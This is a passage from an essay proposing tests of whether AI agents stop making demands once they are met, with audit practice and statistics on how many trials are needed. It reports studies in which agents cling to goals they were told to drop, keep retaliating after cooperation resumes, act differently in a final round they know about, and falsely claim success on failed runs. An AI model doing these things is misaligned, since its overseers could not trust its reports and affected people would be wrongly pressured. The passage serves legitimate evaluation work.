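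Researchers already test agents by changing facts after the agent has read them. *EnvOS* (2026) triggers one change immediately after an agent operating a computer has made a particular observation. In the 40 tasks of *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), the agent reads an altered document, the test restores the original, and the agent passes only if its answer matches the restored version. Checking how an agent behaves when the message reporting a change is lost requires a separate test.

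### Drills and audits

A drill tests people and connections that a simulation leaves out. US stock exchanges hold drills for the market-wide circuit breaker, and certain member firms must take part at least once a year. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) describes a drill on Saturday 11 April 2026. Afterwards, each firm had to confirm that it could process the messages that halt trading and, separately, that it could process the messages that resume it. It also had to confirm that it could send orders as usual after a halt.

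The resume message is the important part of the drill, because a drill that ended with the halt would test only half of the system. But a firm could also satisfy the requirement by confirming that it had "attempted to" do these things. The exchange's proposal for the testing rule, as the SEC describes it, partly makes up for this by requiring firms to report any test messages they could not process. A drill held on a Saturday also can't reproduce the conditions of a market panic.

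An audit checks for holds that are still in place after their cause has ended. The auditor compares each current hold with its original source, as an agent should before escalating.

*ERRAND* (2026) proposes similar checks for the facts in an agent's memory. The agent can use a limited share of its steps to recheck facts, and it also learns from what it comes across while working. Facts unrelated to its usual work don't get these incidental checks, so they become more likely to be out of date without the agent noticing. Outdated holds also differ in how likely someone is to notice them. The owner of a blocked laptop will probably complain, but a borrower may not know that a credit file still shows a missed payment. Auditors should therefore spend more time on holds that nobody is likely to complain about.

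### Inserting compliance into an agent's run

The most direct way to test whether a language-model agent stands down is to let it make demands, have the other side comply at a chosen step, and count the demands that follow. No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this, so this design is a proposal.

The closest existing test is in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), where agents managed a simulated investment fund. Each agent was to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The fund reached that size at a preset step whatever the agent did, and the agent had to look up the fund's size to find out that it had.

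Arike and colleagues scored two failures separately: buying the wrong stocks after the switch and failing to sell the old ones. Failing to sell was the larger problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost stopped buying the wrong stocks but kept more of its old ones as the first phase grew longer. A refund agent could similarly stop sending emails but leave its dispute open, so the test has to count actions still in effect, such as open disputes, as well as new messages.

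The four models in that experiment are old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that most newer models noticed the switch. But when they took over a run from GPT-4o mini, many put new money into the right stocks and did not sell the old ones. After the longer runs, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected everything within ten steps. An agent that inherits a hostile dispute from another agent may therefore behave worse than one that started its own.

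The proposed test varies three things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| When the shop pays | After 1, 5 or 20 demands |
| What the agent can see | The full history, the last ten messages, or a short list of what is done and what remains |
| The earlier exchange | Polite, or hostile on both sides |

With 20 different disputes in each of the 18 combinations, the test has 360 runs in which the shop pays. Each should have a matching run that is identical except that the shop never pays. An agent that writes as rarely as Opus 5.5 did in the refund study might send nothing after a payment even if it hasn't noticed the money. The matching run shows how many messages it would have sent if the shop had not paid.

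*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) models players who judge each other by average behaviour over the last *k* periods, and proves that one defection affects their responses for between *k* and 2*k* periods. If language models behaved like this, an agent that sees only the last ten messages would need 10 to 20 peaceful messages before it stopped reacting to a hostile one.

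A short list of what has been done and what remains may work better than a full message history. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) reports 120 runs on tasks whose requirements changed partway through. Agents with their full message history passed 11% of the time, while agents given only what was done and what remained passed 52%. If the history includes a hostile exchange, the test should also be run with meaningless text of the same length in its place, to separate the effect of hostility from that of a long prompt. In most of Arike and colleagues' comparisons, meaningless text caused much less drift than a real history of pursuing the earlier goal.

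Experiments with repeated games suggest that prior hostility matters, but few isolate what happens once the hostility ends. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested this with an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, but when told that the other player could make mistakes, it resumed cooperation in the third round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models and reported how often each one cooperated after the other player had. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92.8% of the time, but that figure includes games in which nobody had ever defected, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the model stops retaliating.

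Affonso's results also show why the agent shouldn't know when the test will end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through the ninth round and never in the tenth, which it knew was the last. An agent that expects the run to end might keep threatening a shop for that reason alone. The agent being tested also has to be free to do nothing, unlike the agents in the original Vending-Bench.

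Testers should check the results in the simulated card account, outbox and dispute system rather than rely on the agent's closing summary. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents on one customer-service benchmark claimed success in 3% to 48% of their failed runs, depending on the setting. Testers should also run the model with and without the program that controls R-17's disputes, because that program could hide the model's failure to stop making demands.

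When an agent carries on, replaying the run can help locate the fault. The tester returns to the moment after the payment, changes the agent's record to say that the £60 has arrived, and restarts the run. If the agent now stands down, it had failed to detect or record the payment. If it still makes demands, the fault is in how it decides what to do. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) used this method on agents that had overlooked something in their surroundings, and correcting their beliefs by hand markedly raised their success rate.

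Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with a note that wrongly forbade an agent to contact anyone. The agent made a permitted enquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the note left in place, and in all 60 with the note corrected.

### How many trials are enough

A system that releases everyone on time in 300 independent trials could still have a false-hold rate of about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In general, if *n* trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. For samples of more than 30, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

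If a company places 10,000 holds a day and everyone complies, a 1% failure rate means 100 stuck holds a day. To be equally confident that no more than one hold a day gets stuck, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

These figures depend on the trials being independent, but copies of one model may not fail independently, because they have the same training and usually the same instructions. If the model treats the phrase "refund processed" as a stalling tactic, every copy may make that mistake with every shop that uses the phrase. In *OptionWorld*, 64.8% of failures came from tasks that the same system failed in all three of its runs. If each system had kept its average failure rate but failed independently from run to run, the figure would have been about 41%.

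Repeating a few scenarios therefore provides less evidence than running the same number of different ones. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 scenarios repeated 30 times each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 14%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from results with no failures, so it is safer to write 300 different scenarios than to run 10 of them 30 times each.

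Shared faults can also cause many failures at once. A 1% rate could mean 100 stuck holds every day, or none for 99 days and then 10,000 at once, when there would be too few staff to release people by hand. Using a different model to check for stuck holds may help. The five *OptionWorld* systems that ran on the same software produced 425 cases in which a system failed a task all three times. In 305 of those cases, another system completed the task at least once.

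The company should repeat its tests whenever the model changes, because an upgrade can make earlier results irrelevant. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions of Google's Flash models.

Audits limit the harm from failures that the tests miss. If holds get stuck at a steady rate and a weekly audit finds them all, each one lasts an average of three and a half days too long. A daily audit would reduce that to 12 hours.
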